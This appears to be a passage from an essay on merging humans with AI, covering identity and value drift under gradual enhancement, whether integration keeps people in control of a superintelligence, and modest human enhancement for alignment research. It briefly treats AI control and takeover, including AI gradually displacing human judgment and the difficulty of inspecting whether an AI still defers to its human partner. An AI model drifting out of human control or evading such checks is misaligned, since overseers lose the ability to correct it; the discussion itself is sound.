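A person who did only a small share of the thinking could still be in charge, just as the captain of a rowing ship directs it without rowing. One test is to ask what would happen if either partner left. If the person would have the same aims without the machine, but less power to achieve them, then the person has assimilated the machine's abilities. If the same projects would continue for the same reasons without the person, it would make more sense to say that the machine has assimilated the person.

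Someone could pass from one condition to the other without noticing. A mathematician might start by having the AI layer check her proofs. The next year it suggests which approach to try, and she usually agrees. Then it suggests which problems to work on, and its choices are so good that she stops considering others. Eventually it shapes her sense of which mathematics is worth doing. Each change is small, and she approves of all of them. At the end, she feels she has worked out theorems that the machine would have proved on the same day without her.

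The philosopher Susan Schneider discusses this kind of gradual change in *Artificial You* (2019). Many people who want to merge with AI believe that a person is a pattern of memories and ways of thinking, and survives as long as that pattern continues. Schneider points out that an enhancement is meant to change the pattern. Someone who holds this view needs to say how much change a person can survive, and nobody has given a convincing rule. A series of upgrades could therefore produce a brilliant successor who is no longer the original person, even if no single upgrade killed anyone.

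One familiar thought experiment doesn't show that a person would survive integration with a superintelligence. In it, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person acts the same throughout and never reports a difference, which suggests that they survive. Schneider doubts that even this is safe, because nobody knows whether such chips can support consciousness. The chips also do only what the old neurons did, so the pattern stays the same, whereas a link to a superintelligence is meant to add thinking that the brain could never have done.

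Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that a brain extension with the same basic design as the brain could gradually grow together with it and leave a person's values roughly as they were. A program that worked very differently might change those values. But an extension that had to resemble a brain would presumably lack some of the advantages of machines, so the safest kind of merging may also help people the least in keeping up with them.

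One could answer that everybody changes. A five-year-old becomes an adult with different tastes, beliefs and ambitions, and hardly anyone thinks the child has died. On this view, people's old values shouldn't stop them from choosing to grow into something greater. Some people would gladly accept this, perhaps reasonably, but Pugnet proposes something different. The argument was supposed to show that integration keeps humans in control, and a future controlled by a successor with new values is close to what its advocates were trying to prevent.

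People also couldn't rely on how the link felt. Urban came around to Musk's idea when it struck him that "The AI would be me." In the experiments by Fisher, Goddu and Keil, using an ordinary search engine made people overrate what they could explain by themselves. If a machine's ideas arrived as one's own thoughts, their source would be even harder to notice. Scientists can't yet test this directly because no such link exists. *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, from the MIT Media Lab, simulates the effects on human agency instead, and gives the technology's immaturity as one reason.

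### Smarter people and slower machines

Making people smarter could be worthwhile even if they never kept up. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the race with AI hopeless but still think that humanity should be augmenting humans, because smarter people might help to "find a way out of this mess". Researchers working out how to align a superintelligence need to solve a hard problem before one exists, so they don't have to match it, and a modest improvement might be enough. niplav gives the example of a person who can hold about 11 items in mind where others manage 7. With that extra capacity, a researcher who keeps losing track of one part of an argument while thinking about another might notice a flaw they would otherwise miss.

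This modest claim avoids most of the objections to integration because it doesn't require people to match a machine's speed or let an AI system do their thinking. Enhancement could also come from drugs or genetics, with no link to a machine.

One difficulty with this argument is that the people who build AI systems could use the same enhancements, which would speed up AI development as well as safety research. Greater intelligence might therefore change nothing unless safety researchers got it first or it came with greater wisdom. niplav notes that many AI developers are already extremely intelligent and still do work that may be dangerous. Greatly enhanced people could also be dangerous themselves if they became "drunk with power". Many people in history should not have been trusted with so much power, which is a reason to doubt the claim in *Biological superintelligence* that minds built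 like human ones would avoid the alignment problem altogether.

Modest enhancement also takes time, and at the present pace there may be very little time left. If AI doubled every three years instead of every 3.6 months, a tenfold gain in human ability would last ten years instead of one. If AI development stopped, the gain would last until it resumed. Anyone who believes that people have only a short time to set the terms of integration has the same reason to want more time. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and say that human augmentation is no substitute for halting AI research and development.

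*Humanity's Next Leap* rejects strict limits on AI because they would take an unprecedented amount of government surveillance and coercion. It says people will probably accept the risk for now, and it presents a faster fusion of humans and machines as one of the breakthroughs they will need to keep their grasp on the world. The surveillance and coercion are a real drawback, but requiring every powerful AI system to keep a human partner would also take inspectors, and their job might be harder. A large data centre is difficult to hide because it takes up a lot of land and uses as much electricity as a town. It would be much harder to tell from outside whether the AI running in it still waited for its human partner to agree.
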